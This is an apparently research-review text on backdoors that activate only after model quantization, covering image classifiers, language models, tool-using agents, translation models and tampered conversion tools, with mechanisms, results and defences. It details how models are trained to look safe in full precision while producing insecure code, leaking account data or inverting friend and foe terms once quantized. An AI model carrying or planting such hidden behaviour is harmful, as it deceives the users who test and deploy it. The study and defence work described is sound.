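Li and colleagues suspected that 100 passes were too few for the first step. With 400, accuracy rose to 93.03% on CIFAR-10 and 58.5% on Tiny ImageNet. The backdoor still succeeded 97.43% of the time on CIFAR-10 at 8 bits and 96.49% at 4 bits. The method therefore worked for a second team, but it may need about four times as much initial training as the first team reported. Li and colleagues used PyTorch and didn't include traffic signs, so their results don't directly test the TensorFlow Lite findings.

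### Four detectors, before and after quantization

Ma and colleagues tried four backdoor detectors. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign every image to that class, and it treats an unusually small pattern as a sign of a backdoor. STRIP strongly disturbs an input image in many different ways and flags the image if the network's prediction never changes. ABS alters the values of individual neurons to find any that dominate the output. MNTD is a classifier trained on the outputs of many clean and backdoored networks.

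None of the detectors found the backdoor in a source model. Neural Cleanse flagged one model, ResNet50 on MNIST, but it identified the wrong target classes and reconstructed the wrong trigger.

After quantization, the results were mixed:

- **STRIP** could separate images with the trigger from ordinary ones.
- **Neural Cleanse** flagged four of the nine TensorFlow Lite networks, and both PyTorch versions of the one network tested there. The published scores and the accompanying text disagree about which four. In the scores, the only traffic-sign network flagged is ResNet18, while the text names VGG16 and ResNet50.
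- **ABS and MNTD** found nothing.

ABS and MNTD also failed on ordinary backdoors in full precision, so their failure here is weak evidence about quantization. The low success rates in the source models are much stronger evidence of dormancy, because even a tester who knows the trigger would see normal behaviour.

An attacker can also make the backdoor harder to detect in the quantized model by having the square work only on images from one class. On ResNet18, this version had a success rate of 0.6% before quantization and 97.5% after, and all four detectors missed it both times. Three of them could be expected to miss it because they assume that the trigger works on any image.

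### Would users inspect the shipped model?

The attack assumes that users inspect the source model but not the quantized versions they ship. The most convincing reason Ma and colleagues give for this is the lack of suitable tools.

A user would have to rebuild the TensorFlow Lite network in floating point to run Neural Cleanse on it. Even then, the result may be unreliable. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Neural Cleanse detected ordinary backdoors in both full-precision networks but missed them in the 8-bit versions, where they still worked more than 99% of the time. STRIP needs only the network's outputs, and it did well on the quantized models.

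Speed is a weaker reason for not testing the quantized model. At six seconds an image, the whole GTSRB test set would take about 21 hours on the team's computer, which is slow but possible. The target device does integer arithmetic quickly, so a user who has one can run tests on it. That would be enough for STRIP or an accuracy test, but not for a method that needs gradients.

The paper's results weaken its argument that every quantized version needs a separate inspection. The backdoor in one source model became active in all three TensorFlow Lite modes, so inspecting one converted version would have revealed something about the others. A different framework or bit-width would still need its own test, but a company only has to test the versions it ships.

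The assumptions about the victim are also in tension, since the victim lacks the skill and computing power to inspect a quantized network yet runs research-grade detectors on the source model. Tian and colleagues describe a more believable arrangement, in which a model repository screens uploads, and a developer downloads a screened model, compresses it, checks its accuracy and leaves security to the repository. They admit that such screening was not common in 2021. In this arrangement, the attack can work without anyone being careless, because the repository doesn't know how the developer will compress the model and the developer believes the security work is finished. Both teams recommend inspecting the quantized model itself.

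### From cropped signs to a vehicle

A GTSRB classifier does only a small part of what a car's perception system does. It receives a sign that has already been found, cropped from the photograph and resized to 32×32 pixels, and it only has to choose among 43 labels. In these experiments, the team also wrote the trigger, a white square, directly into the image file, so it always has the same size, position and brightness.

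In a vehicle, the software has to find the sign first. According to *FIGhost* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), most traffic-sign systems use object detectors, which locate and classify signs in a whole street scene. An attacker can therefore do things that aren't possible with a cropped image, such as making the detector overlook a sign or report a stop sign on a blank board. A car may also have separate networks for finding lanes and for locating other vehicles in three dimensions. Those that locate vehicles often combine cameras with laser scanners, as in the systems that *BadFusion* (2024) attacks.

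Ordinary backdoors, which are active in full precision, work on such systems. *BadDet* (2022) planted them in two common object detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, and fine-tuning on another, clean dataset did not remove them. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) attacked four lane-detection networks using physical objects as triggers and confirmed the effect on two unmanned vehicles. The trigger in *FIGhost* is a heart painted on the sign in fluorescent ink, which is invisible until the attacker shines ultraviolet light on it.

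There seems to be no published test of quantization-conditioned backdoors with a driving system or a physical trigger. Ma and colleagues expected object detectors to be vulnerable but left the experiment to others. In June 2026, *Quantization as a Malicious Task* still used only CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet for its image experiments.

The closest work is *Behavior Backdoor for Deep Learning Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which lists two object detectors among its targets but uses everyday photographs instead of street scenes. The main text gives results only for image classifiers and deepfake detectors and leaves the object detectors to a supplement. The backdoor also has no input trigger. Once quantized, the network assigns nearly every image to the attacker's chosen class, so anyone who tried it on a few pictures would notice.

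A physical trigger would make the attacker's task harder, because its appearance changes with distance and light. Yuan and colleagues photographed their ink under different conditions and generated images for the conditions in between. In a quantization-conditioned version, the trigger would have to activate the backdoor in the shipped model across this whole range of appearances without affecting the source model. An attacker could try the two-step method, planting a backdoor that works on the road and then retraining the source model to remove it. It's unclear whether the small weight changes that 8-bit rounding allows would be enough to hide such a backdoor in an object detector.

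## Language models that turn malicious when users quantize them

People who run language models on their own computers often have to quantize them first, and many download them from strangers. In 2024, Egashira and colleagues adapted Ma and colleagues' two-step method to language models and replaced its approximate limits on the weights with exact ones.

### Exact rounding intervals

The attack targeted three formats that users can apply with Hugging Face's software: LLM.int8(), which uses 8 bits, and the 4-bit formats NF4 and FP4. Each format divides a block's weights by the scale *s*, the largest absolute weight in the block, and rounds the results to the nearest values on a fixed list, α₁, α₂ and so on in ascending order. A weight *w* that rounds to αⱼ will keep doing so as long as

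$$s \cdot \frac{\alpha_{j-1} + \alpha_j}{2} < w < s \cdot \frac{\alpha_j + \alpha_{j+1}}{2}$$

For the first and last values on the list, the interval ends at the value itself.

Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.8 and the list includes 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. A weight of 0.25 becomes 0.3125 when divided by 0.8, rounds to 0.3, and acts as 0.24 in the quantized model. The attacker can move this weight anywhere between 0.20 and 0.28 without changing the quantized model. If the largest weight grew to 0.9, the same weight would act as 0.27, and the rest of the block would shift too. If the attacker freezes the largest weight and keeps the others in their intervals, the quantized model stays the same however long the source model is retrained.

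The same guarantee can cover several formats at once. If a weight's interval is 0.20 to 0.28 in one format and 0.23 to 0.31 in another, the attacker keeps the weight between 0.23 and 0.28. This overlap is never empty because it always contains the weight's starting value. In their main experiments, Egashira and colleagues used the overlap of all three formats, so a single model became malicious in whichever format the user picked.

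The intervals may still be too narrow to contain a source model that behaves well. Wider intervals seem to help the attack. The intervals in Phi-2, a general-purpose model, were on average 1.7 times as wide as those in the code-writing model StarCoder-1b, and the attack produced a larger difference between the source and quantized versions of Phi-2. However, two models are weak evidence for a general rule.

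The attack depends on the intervals. When the team retrained StarCoder-1b without them, the bad behaviour disappeared from the quantized versions as well. The attack works without the penalty that Ma's team put on changes in the quantized weights. Adding it back made the attack slightly stronger but lengthened the retraining from 84 minutes to 41 hours.

### Insecure code, advertisements and refusals

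In the main experiment, the team trained StarCoder-3b, which has 3 billion parameters, to prefer insecure code. They then retrained the source model to prefer secure code while keeping each weight within its interval. They used an automatic code analyser to measure the share of the model's completions that contained no vulnerability.

| StarCoder-3b | Secure code | HumanEval | MBPP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
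| Original, full precision | 70.5% | 20.2% | 29.3% | 26.8% |
| Attacked, full precision | 82.6% | 23.6% | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| Attacked, LLM.int8() | 2.8% | 19.8% | 26.9% | 25.7% |
| Attacked, NF4 | 5.6% | 19.5% | 26.4% | 25.2% |
| Attacked, FP4 | 7.2% | 20.9% | 26.0% | 25.5% |

HumanEval and MBPP test whether a model can write short programs that work, and every attacked version scored within 3.4 points of the original on both. A user who tested only the quantized model's programming ability would notice nothing wrong. The stable MMLU scores are weaker evidence that the model's abilities were preserved, because MMLU is a multiple-choice test and the original model scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

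The attacked source model also writes secure code more often than the original, so someone comparing models on security would have a reason to choose it. That reason was even stronger with Phi-2, where the attack raised the source model's rate of secure code from 78.2% to 98.0%, while the 8-bit version scored 18.5%.

The security tests covered only the four kinds of Python vulnerability that the training targeted. The 2.8% therefore means that an attacker can choose a few weaknesses and have the quantized model produce them in almost every task where they could occur, not that nearly all the code the model writes is insecure.

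These attacks don't need a trigger. In another experiment, Gemma-2b mentioned McDonald's in 0.13% of its answers to 1,500 ordinary instructions at full precision and in 74.5% after 8-bit quantization. A third attack made the FP4 version of the same model refuse 39.1% of harmless requests, compared with 0.73% for the source model. Users would soon notice either behavior, whereas insecure code can pass for an ordinary mistake. Safety training did not protect Phi-3, which mentioned McDonald's in 0.27% of its answers before quantization and 72.3% after.

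*Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) made the training stronger by widening the gap between the model's probabilities of harmful and harmless answers. In *ReQOR*, Seo, Park and Park (2026) ran this attack and the 2024 one on the same models. The McDonald's rate on Qwen2.5-3B, averaged over the same three formats, was 22% with the 2024 method and 76% with the newer one.

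The stronger attack was harder to hide, however. When Seo and colleagues used it to make Qwen2.5-3B comply with harmful requests, the source models complied with 15% of them on average before quantization, while those made with the 2024 method complied with none. One Gemma source model complied with 67%, which even a basic safety test at full precision should catch.

Fine-tuning may also be a less reliable remedy for language models than for Hong and colleagues' image classifiers, where it removed the attacks. *Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models* (Dong et al.) describes an attack that disables a model's safety training when the model is quantized, and that still works after the user has fine-tuned the model for another task.

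### GGUF, where exact intervals are not available

The 2024 attack targeted simple formats, but many people use more elaborate ones. The most popular are probably GGUF's k-quants, which come with the programs llama.cpp and ollama. In 2025, *Mind the Gap* counted more than 70,000 k-quant models on Hugging Face and over 100 million downloads through popular software.

Because a k-quant fits each scale to 16 or 32 weights together, the attack can only estimate how far each weight can move without changing its quantized value. It lets the weight move anywhere between its original value and its quantized value, so a weight of 0.437 that becomes 0.4 can move down towards 0.4 but not up. This move reduces the rounding error, so it is unlikely to change how the weight is quantized. Most weights keep their quantized values in practice, though this is not guaranteed, and the attack can tolerate some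 changes.

Estimated intervals leave less room to hide the malicious behaviour. For LLM.int8() and NF4, where exact intervals can also be calculated, the estimated ones were three to four times narrower. When the attack targeted NF4, the attacked Qwen2.5-3B model wrote secure code 77.8% of the time before quantization with estimated intervals, compared with 82.6% with exact ones. The original model scored 69.3%, so the narrower intervals still left enough room to hide the behaviour.

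Llama 3.1-8B, the largest model in the study, wrote secure code 71.5% of the time before the attack. When the attack targeted one k-quant type at a time, the full-precision models wrote secure code at least 99.7% of the time, and their quantized versions did so between 13.5% and 20.0% of the time. A single full-precision model built to attack nine types at once scored 100%, and its quantized versions scored between 11.3% and 44.4%.

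Covering nine types is harder than covering the three simple formats because the estimated intervals may not overlap. If one type rounds a weight up and another rounds it down, the attacker cannot move the weight. The team widened the intervals to solve this, but doing so makes some quantized weights more likely to change. The McDonald's attack weakened more than the insecure-code attack, with rates from 23.9% to 85.9% across the nine types.

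GGUF's k-quants take more computation, so users commonly download a model that a third party has already quantized and uploaded. A volunteer can therefore spread the attack without knowing it, and users may never handle the original model. Any safety scores on the original model's page apply to the full-precision version, not the quantized one they downloaded.

### AWQ, GPTQ and the outlier attack

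AWQ and GPTQ, two methods common on servers, use calibration data to decide how to quantize. AWQ uses the data to set its scales, then rounds each weight independently. GPTQ rounds the weights one at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for each error, so a weight's final value depends on the weights rounded before it.

This difference matters for any attack that relies on intervals. *AGENTQ* (Liu and Yan, 2026) reports an 87% success rate with AWQ and 0% with GPTQ. The malicious model from the first step still misbehaved after GPTQ, so GPTQ doesn't remove the behaviour itself. The attack fails at the second step because, once the attacker retrains the source model, GPTQ's adjustments move the weights to different quantized values.

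GPTQ is not a dependable defence, though. Whether it stops an interval attack seems to depend on the behaviour and the model. In *Mind the Gap*, an attacked Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote secure code 96.0% of the time at full precision and 42.6% after GPTQ, but the McDonald's attack on the same model almost completely failed, with a rate of 1.1%.

*Widening the Gap* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem with a different attack. It exploits the fact that one very large weight, an outlier, makes rounding coarser for all the weights that share its scale. Suppose a simple 4-bit quantizer sets its step size to one seventh of the largest weight in a block. If that weight is 0.07, the step is 0.01, and a weight of 0.02 is stored as two steps. If the attacker adds an outlier of 0.7, the step becomes 0.1, and the 0.02 rounds to zero.

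The earlier attacks hide malicious behaviour in small rounding errors, while the outlier attack uses quantization to disable the part of the network that suppresses the behaviour. According to Seo and colleagues, most of the network learns the malicious behaviour, and one part, which contains the outliers, learns to suppress it. Quantization sets the weights around the outliers to zero, so the suppression stops working and the behaviour appears. The attacker doesn't have to predict the exact value of every quantized weight, only that many will become zero.

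*Widening the Gap* reports high success rates against AWQ, GPTQ and GGUF's I-quants, all of which use calibration data. It also states that earlier attacks had consistently failed against such methods, which is a little too strong because an attack had partly succeeded against GPTQ a year earlier.

Seo and colleagues tested the outlier attack independently, using its official code, but only on LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4. It worked in eight of nine combinations of model and format, with an average success rate of 68%, and none of the source models misbehaved. It failed completely in the ninth, Qwen2.5-3B under FP4. Adding random noise to the weights, which usually weakens the interval attacks, made little difference. These results support the basic mechanism, but Seo and colleagues didn't test the claim about advanced quantizers.

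### Models that act through tools

Liu and Yan mainly study agents, language models that can call software tools such as a search engine or a payment system. An attack on an agent can do damage before anyone reads its output. In one test, a quantized agent working on a banking task copied private account values into an outgoing transaction, 20 times out of 20 for each value. The full-precision version never did so in 100 attempts.

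They found agents harder to attack than chat models. When they applied the 2024 method directly to Qwen3.5-4B, the quantized model made about five tool calls where one was needed, and its accuracy at choosing tools fell to 42% of the base model's. Few people would keep using such an agent. Limiting the malicious training to part of the network raised the accuracy to 94% of the base model's.

Unlike the earlier language-model attacks, this one uses a trigger phrase. In tests across six models and three tasks, no model did what the attacker wanted on any triggered input before quantization. After quantization, the attack succeeded on 76% to 100% of triggered inputs, depending on the model and task, counting only the quantization format in which each attack worked best.

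The benchmark also suggested that the tool-selection attack stayed silent without the trigger, but a more realistic trial contradicted this. Liu and Yan gave a 9-billion-parameter model three ordinary tools and the diagnostic tool that the attack was meant to call, and asked it to calculate an investment return. The full-precision version made the right call and stopped. The NF4 version made the right call and then called the diagnostic tool nine times, although the request contained no trigger. The benchmark had missed this because its trigger-free questions never offered the model that tool. (The result was the same in all ten runs, but the settings left almost no randomness in the output, so ten runs are little better than one.)

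Anyone testing a quantized agent should therefore give it the same tools it will have in the product. When the trigger was present, the full-precision version didn't call the diagnostic tool, but part of its output was unusable in every run, which was a clue that something was wrong.

### One shipped model, many source models

Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, give a name to the set of source models that share a shipped model: a *quantization behavioural equivalence class*. For a source model *M* and a quantizer *Q*, it is

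$$\mathcal{E}_Q(M) = \{M' : Q(M') = Q(M)\}$$

If the quantization scales are fixed, the full-precision networks that quantize to the same model form a box with one dimension for each weight, spanning that weight's rounding interval. For a network with two weights and the intervals 0.35 to 0.45 and 0.15 to 0.25, the box is a square, and every point in it quantizes to (0.4, 0.2).

Models in the same class can provably behave differently. Suppose a weight affects the network's output on some input, and its interval has nonzero width. As that weight moves within its interval and the others stay fixed, the output changes continuously, so at least two positions give different outputs. Both positions round to the same value, so the two source models have the same shipped model.

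That shipped model can match at most one of the two on this input. The proof doesn't establish the size of the difference, which may be far too small to matter unless the network was already close to changing its answer. Only experiments show that a class can contain both a harmless model and a harmful one.

Dardini and colleagues looked for such classes in two translation models, NLLB-200 and M2M100, which each have slightly over a billion parameters. They trained the models to swap friend and foe when translating military messages from English into Ukrainian, then retrained the source models to translate correctly. Once the model was quantized, "Friendly forces approaching from north" could become "Hostile forces approaching from north". The success rate is the share of friend-or-foe terms that the model inverts. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches the wording of a reference,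 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Version | Terms inverted | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | Source | 0% | 22.87 |
| NLLB-200 | LLM.int8() | 55.96% | 17.32 |
| NLLB-200 | NF4 | 82.27% | 17.17 |
| M2M100 | Source | 0% | 33.42 |
| M2M100 | LLM.int8() | 83.32% | 27.13 |
| M2M100 | NF4 | 85.02% | 31.30 |

The attack clearly works on translation models, which are designed differently from chat models, but it is less clear how well the attack stays hidden. The paper describes a loss of 5 to 6 BLEU points at full precision, but it gives no scores for the untampered models, and the only losses of that size in the table come from quantizing the source models. The messages were also generated from templates, which probably made the swap easier to learn than it would be with real messages.

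In a second experiment, summaries of political texts shifted to the right after quantization, by up to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. The team had retrained the source models on left-leaning text, so part of that shift may come from the source models' left lean.

### When the user picks a different quantizer

Dardini and colleagues also prepared attacks for LLM.int8() alone, then quantized the source models with other formats. NLLB-200 inverted 83.99% of the terms under LLM.int8(), 46.33% under NF4 and 5.12% under FP4. M2M100 inverted 86.44% under LLM.int8(), but only about 5% under NF4 and 6% under FP4. The political shift almost vanished in the 4-bit formats and in some cases reversed.

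A likely reason is that only the quantizer that supplied the intervals fully undoes the attacker's retraining. Suppose retraining moves many weights by 0.001, and all of them stay within their 8-bit intervals. The 8-bit quantizer undoes every move. A 4-bit quantizer with a step of 0.016 undoes about 15 in 16, but the remaining weights cross a rounding boundary and move by 0.016, 16 times as far as retraining moved them. The average move is still about 0.001, so the effect of retraining survives and the quantized model behaves more like the harmless source model.

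The size of the effect is uncertain. Each result comes from a single run, and NLLB-200's rate under LLM.int8() is 55.96% in one experiment and 83.99% in the other. M2M100's rate under NF4 may be low partly because the model translated badly in that format, with a BLEU score of only 8.64. The paper's results for the INT4 format are identical to its FP4 results for all four models, so the two tests may have used the same format.

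Choosing an unexpected quantizer can therefore help against an attacker who prepared for only one. It protects much less against an attacker who used the overlap of several formats, as Egashira's team did in 2024, or who used outliers. Dardini and colleagues did not prepare for NF4, but they raised NLLB-200's rate under NF4 from 46.33% to 71.75% by correcting fewer of the source model's weights.

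### What carries over to vision networks

The argument for exact intervals depends only on the weights and the rounding rule, so it applies to image classifiers too. The conversion tool merges layers before it rounds, so an attacker would have to calculate the intervals for the merged weights. The GGUF results suggest that a more complicated converter may not be safer.

The guarantee is weaker for vision networks that run entirely on integers, because it doesn't cover their activations. Retraining the source model can change the activation ranges that the converter records, which changes the shipped model even though all its quantized weights stay the same. These changes may not protect users much, since Ma and colleagues' backdoor worked with every activation setting they tried.

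An attacker targeting a classifier would usually need a trigger, because a sign classifier that gives wrong answers on ordinary images will fail its accuracy test. An attack on a chat model can work without one, since the model can advertise a restaurant and still pass a multiple-choice test.

Success rates for text don't reliably predict success rates for images. A language model generates each word from the words it has already produced, and Seo and colleagues point out that the differences caused by quantization accumulate from one word to the next. An image classifier answers in a single pass, so a small difference cannot grow.

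The outlier attack might work on vision networks, but *Widening the Gap* tested only language models. The 8-bit formats common in vision would make the attack harder. They have 127 steps on each side of zero, so an outlier has to be more than 254 times as large as a weight to round it to zero, compared with 14 times in the 4-bit example above. If each channel has its own scale, the attacker would also need an outlier in every channel they wanted to disable.

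### Evidence of public use

Egashira, Liu and Dardini's teams showed that these attacks are feasible, using models they built themselves. None of them reports finding an attacked model on a public hub or documents a real victim. Liu and Yan state that they do not claim any particular public model is poisoned, and that their concern is with testing only at full precision. Dardini and colleagues say that their experiments do not measure how common such attacks are.

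The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that nobody has used the attack. In 2024, Egashira and colleagues wrote that popular model-sharing platforms did not thoroughly test quantized versions, so a poisoned model could have gone unnoticed. Some possible harms, such as insecure code or a mistranslated word, also look like a small model's ordinary errors.

Lack of access to the method has probably not held attackers back. The code for the 2024 and GGUF attacks is public, and Seo and colleagues ran the outlier attack from its released code. Liu and Yan chose not to release their poisoned models, and Dardini and colleagues do not plan to release theirs.

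## A backdoor added by the quantization tool

In the attacks on classifiers and language models above, the attacker manipulates the source model or its training data, and an untampered quantization tool then activates the backdoor. QuRA, which Chen and colleagues published at the NDSS security conference in 2026, leaves the source model clean and instead uses tampered conversion software to add the backdoor while rounding the weights. The victim gives a trained network and a small calibration dataset to a conversion service or a downloaded package, gets back a quantized file and checks its accuracy.

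An attacker who prepares a source model has to predict which quantizer the victim will use, and a wrong guess can break the attack, as GPTQ broke Liu and Yan's. A QuRA attacker doesn't have to predict this, because the quantization tool itself adds the backdoor. Chen and colleagues overstate the difference when they write that the earlier attackers must control both training and quantization. Those attackers rely on the victim's own clean tool, and the outlier attack in *Widening the Gap* works with several quantizers that its attacker doesn't control. Unlike the earlier attacks, QuRA cannot affect anyone who quantizes the model with a clean tool.

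### Honest tools also choose the rounding direction

Rounding each weight to the nearest value often doesn't give the most accurate network. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2020), in *Up or Down?*, quantized the first layer of ResNet18 to 4 bits 100 times, rounding each weight up or down at random. Rounding to nearest gave 52.29% accuracy on ImageNet. Forty-eight of the random versions did better, and the best reached 63.06%.

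The reason is that rounding errors interact. In the paper's example with two weights, the increase in loss is proportional to Δ₁² + Δ₂² + Δ₁Δ₂, where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the rounding errors. Suppose each weight lies 0.4 of a quantization step above its lower neighbour:

| Rounding | Errors, in steps | Relative increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both down (nearest) | −0.4, −0.4 | 0.48 |
| First up, second down | +0.6, −0.4 | 0.28 |
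| First down, second up | −0.4, +0.6 | 0.28 |
| Both up | +0.6, +0.6 | 1.08 |

Rounding one weight the "wrong" way helps because the two errors then partly cancel.

The paper's method, AdaRound, searches for such combinations. For each layer, it looks for the rounded weights *Ŵ* that change the layer's output least on the calibration images *x*:

$$\min_{\hat{W}} \lVert Wx - \hat{W}x \rVert^2$$

Trying every combination would take far too long, so AdaRound gives each weight a number between 0 (down) and 1 (up), adjusts these numbers by gradient descent, and adds a penalty that pushes them to 0 or 1. With 1,024 unlabelled images and ten minutes on a consumer graphics card, it raised the accuracy of a 4-bit ResNet18 from 23.99% to 68.60%, close to the source model's 69.68%.

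Engineers use this method in practice. The guide to Qualcomm's conversion toolkit, *Neural Network Quantization with AI Model Efficiency Toolkit (AIMET)* (2022), recommends AdaRound for low bit-widths and gives 500 to 2,000 images as a typical calibration set. A user would therefore see nothing odd in a converter that requires a few hundred images, optimises for some minutes and rounds many weights away from the nearest value.

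### Adding a second aim

Two of the roundings in the table are equally accurate, and both are more accurate than nearest rounding. If the attacker wants the first weight rounded up, the malicious code can do that without losing accuracy. QuRA searches the whole network for such opportunities.

The code first makes a trigger by putting a small patch in the corner of the calibration images and adjusting its pixels by gradient descent, so that the clean source model already leans towards the attacker's target class. It then goes through the network one layer at a time and works out two directions for each weight, one that helps the backdoor and one that helps accuracy. It finds the first from the gradient of the loss on triggered images, with the target class as the label. It finds the second from a similar calculation on clean images, which includes a term for how rounding errors interact.

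Where the two directions agree, the code fixes the weight's rounding in that direction. Where they conflict, it ranks the weights by how much the attacker's direction helps the backdoor relative to how much it harms accuracy, and uses the attacker's direction for the top few percent. For example, suppose a weight is multiplied by an input of 0.01 on clean images and 5 on triggered ones, and the scale is 0.1. Rounding it the other way changes the sum by 0.001 on clean images but by 0.5 on triggered ones. The code then optimises the remaining weights much as AdaRound does, which recovers some of the lost accuracy. In the last layer, this optimisation also includes the backdoor loss.

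Both the trigger and the choice of weights matter. On a 4-bit ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, the full attack succeeded 87.8% of the time. It succeeded 3.3% of the time without the optimised patch and 2.1% with randomly chosen weights. When the code ignored accuracy in choosing weights, the success rate rose to 93.2%, but clean accuracy fell to 30.7%.

The attack can change each weight more at 4 bits because reversing the direction in which a weight is rounded moves it by one full step, and the steps are larger. If the largest weight in a layer is 0.1, a step is about 0.014 at 4 bits and 0.0008 at 8 bits, 18 times smaller. The code therefore has to move many more weights at 8 bits to get the same effect. In the image experiments, Chen and colleagues gave the attacker 3% of the conflicting weights at 4 bits and 20% at 8 bits, so fewer weights were left to protect accuracy at 8 bits.

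### Results on image classifiers

The team tested ResNet18, VGG16 and a small vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them with the architecture used in language models. The calibration set was 512 unlabelled images for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes), and 1,024 for Tiny ImageNet. The accuracy columns compare standard quantization with QuRA.

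| Network | Dataset | 4-bit accuracy: standard / QuRA | 4-bit attack success | 8-bit accuracy: standard / QuRA | 8-bit attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 91.60% / 91.37% | 87.77% | 92.10% / 88.94% | 35.10% |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-100 | 66.92% / 65.05% | 96.23% | 70.01% / 58.19% | 70.87% |
| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | 53.01% / 53.42% | 78.48% | 53.40% / 20.48% | 95.25% |
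| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 90.32% / 89.68% | 99.87% | 91.13% / 90.49% | 61.31% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-100 | 64.08% / 63.22% | 100% | 65.41% / 65.02% | 83.61% |
| VGG16 | Tiny ImageNet | 50.15% / 51.08% | 89.89% | 50.70% / 41.07% | 98.53% |
| Transformer | CIFAR-10 | 96.36% / 97.30% | 99.99% | 97.53% / 97.21% | 99.22% |
| Transformer | CIFAR-100 | 79.42% / 83.78% | 99.98% | 84.25% / 83.80% | 99.94% |
| Transformer | Tiny ImageNet | 67.46% / 73.22% | 99.96% | 73.73% / 74.72% | 98.13% |

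At 4 bits, the attack is strong on all three networks and lowers accuracy by at most 1.87 points. At 8 bits, the usual format in vision, it is much less reliable on the two convolutional networks. It works best on VGG16 with CIFAR-100, where it succeeds 83.61% of the time and lowers accuracy by 0.39 points. On Tiny ImageNet, ResNet18 lost 33 points of accuracy, which any accuracy test would catch.

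The vision transformer has little resistance at either precision, but part of the effect comes from the patch itself. On Tiny ImageNet, the patch caused the clean source model to classify 30.9% of images as the target class before any rounding.

It's not clear why ResNet18 resists better. Chen and colleagues point to its smaller number of weights per layer and to its skip connections, which carry signals past some layers and so weaken the backdoor. But vision transformers have skip connections too, so these can't be the whole explanation.

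Some networks attacked with QuRA were more accurate than those quantized the standard way, probably because QuRA optimises the rounding and the standard conversion apparently did not. With an ImageNet ResNet18 that Qualcomm offers for download, standard quantization cut accuracy from 69.76% to 56.66%, while QuRA gave 64.02% with a backdoor that worked 99.84% of the time. Nagel's team got 68.60% at 4 bits with AdaRound, which optimises the rounding without adding a backdoor. The settings may differ, but a user who compared QuRA with an optimiser of this kind would probably see that QuRA's accuracy was lower.

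Chen's team also compared QuRA with Ma and colleagues' attack on a 4-bit ResNet18 and concluded that QuRA is stealthier. Ma's attack succeeded more often (99.6% against 87.8%) but lowered accuracy by 6.9 points, against 0.7 for QuRA. Chen's team suggest that 4-bit quantization may have made Ma's attack hard to optimise. These results don't carry over to 8 bits, where Ma's team found almost no loss of accuracy, while QuRA lowered ResNet18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 3 points and succeeded only 35% of the time.

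The attack works poorly with few calibration images. On the 4-bit ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, its success rate was 21.9% with 64 images, 47.6% with 256 and 87.8% with 512. AdaRound without the attack stayed within 2 points of full accuracy on ImageNet with only 256 images. Supplying fewer images might therefore hinder an attacker more than it reduces the user's accuracy, but nobody seems to have tried this as a defence.

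QuRA also worked on BERT, an older language model, but it cannot be applied as is to large language models, because their quantization tools often provide no gradients. *LLMQuA* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by distorting the quantized weights directly so that chosen words take on a different meaning for the model. The attack made models refuse more than 90% of the targeted queries, with a negligible average loss in general ability.

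### Tests against backdoor detectors

Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs possible triggers, flagged seven of the nine 4-bit image classifiers when the attacker made no attempt to hide, missing only two of the transformers. Chen and colleagues then tried two ways to evade it. One adds slightly altered triggers that the network must ignore, so that fewer patterns activate the backdoor and a search is less likely to find one. The other plants backdoors for other classes as well, so that the real target class no longer stands out. Neural Cleanse missed all nine networks in both cases. The published comparison gives no attack success rates for these variants, so it's unclear how much evasion weakens the attack, if at all.

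TED follows how an input's internal representation changes from layer to layer. The paper calls TED's performance poor in most settings, and for VGG16 it caught at most 25% of triggered inputs. It did better on the vision transformer, the network on which QuRA works best, where it caught 93% in one test. MNTD, the classifier trained on other networks' outputs, recognised at most 62% of the attacked models.

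### Checking the converter's work

These detectors look for a backdoor without using the clean source model, which the victim of QuRA still has. The simplest remedy is to convert that model again with an independent tool and ship the new file. This should remove everything the tampered rounding added, though the patch would still have any effect it has on the source model. The reasoning is sound but untested, and the remedy fails if both tools import the same tampered library. Comparing the two files' accuracy would not be enough to detect the backdoor, since QuRA is designed to preserve accuracy.

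**Comparing rounding directions** is more informative. Chen and colleagues suggest checking whether the differences between the source and quantized weights look suspicious, but they did not test this. It should work well if the tool claims to round to the nearest value. With a scale of 0.1, nearest rounding without clipping cannot change a weight by more than 0.05, so a weight of 0.437 stored as 0.5, an error of 0.063, would be suspicious. Such errors should be common in a backdoored model. In some language tests, the code fixed up to 25% of the weights because both aims agreed. If the attacker's direction is unrelated to which value is nearer, half of those weights, or up to one in eight overall, would be rounded to the farther value.

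The same check proves little with AdaRound, because legitimate optimisation also rounds many weights to the farther value. Some defences do this too, including Li and colleagues' EFRAP, which flips rounding directions to disrupt backdoors. The tester then needs a way to tell malicious rounding choices from legitimate ones.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) tested statistical checks of this kind on GGUF language models. The checks could detect randomly placed one-step changes once these affected between 0.02% and 0.2% of the weights, with the threshold depending on how much honest conversions varied. But small, targeted changes to the weights for a single word altered the model's next word in two of three trials without triggering any check. The paper did not test the checks against QuRA, which changes far more weights but also chooses them carefully.

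**Repeating the conversion exactly** avoids the need for statistics. Software projects use *reproducible builds*, in which independent parties compile the same source code and check that they get identical files. The same check can detect a single altered weight if an untampered conversion always produces the same file. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories and found that none recorded everything needed for such a check, although the weights and calibration data were potentially available for 148. When they supplied the missing settings for four repositories, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on an ordinary PC processor. Different compilers can also change the result, so the build settings must be recorded too.

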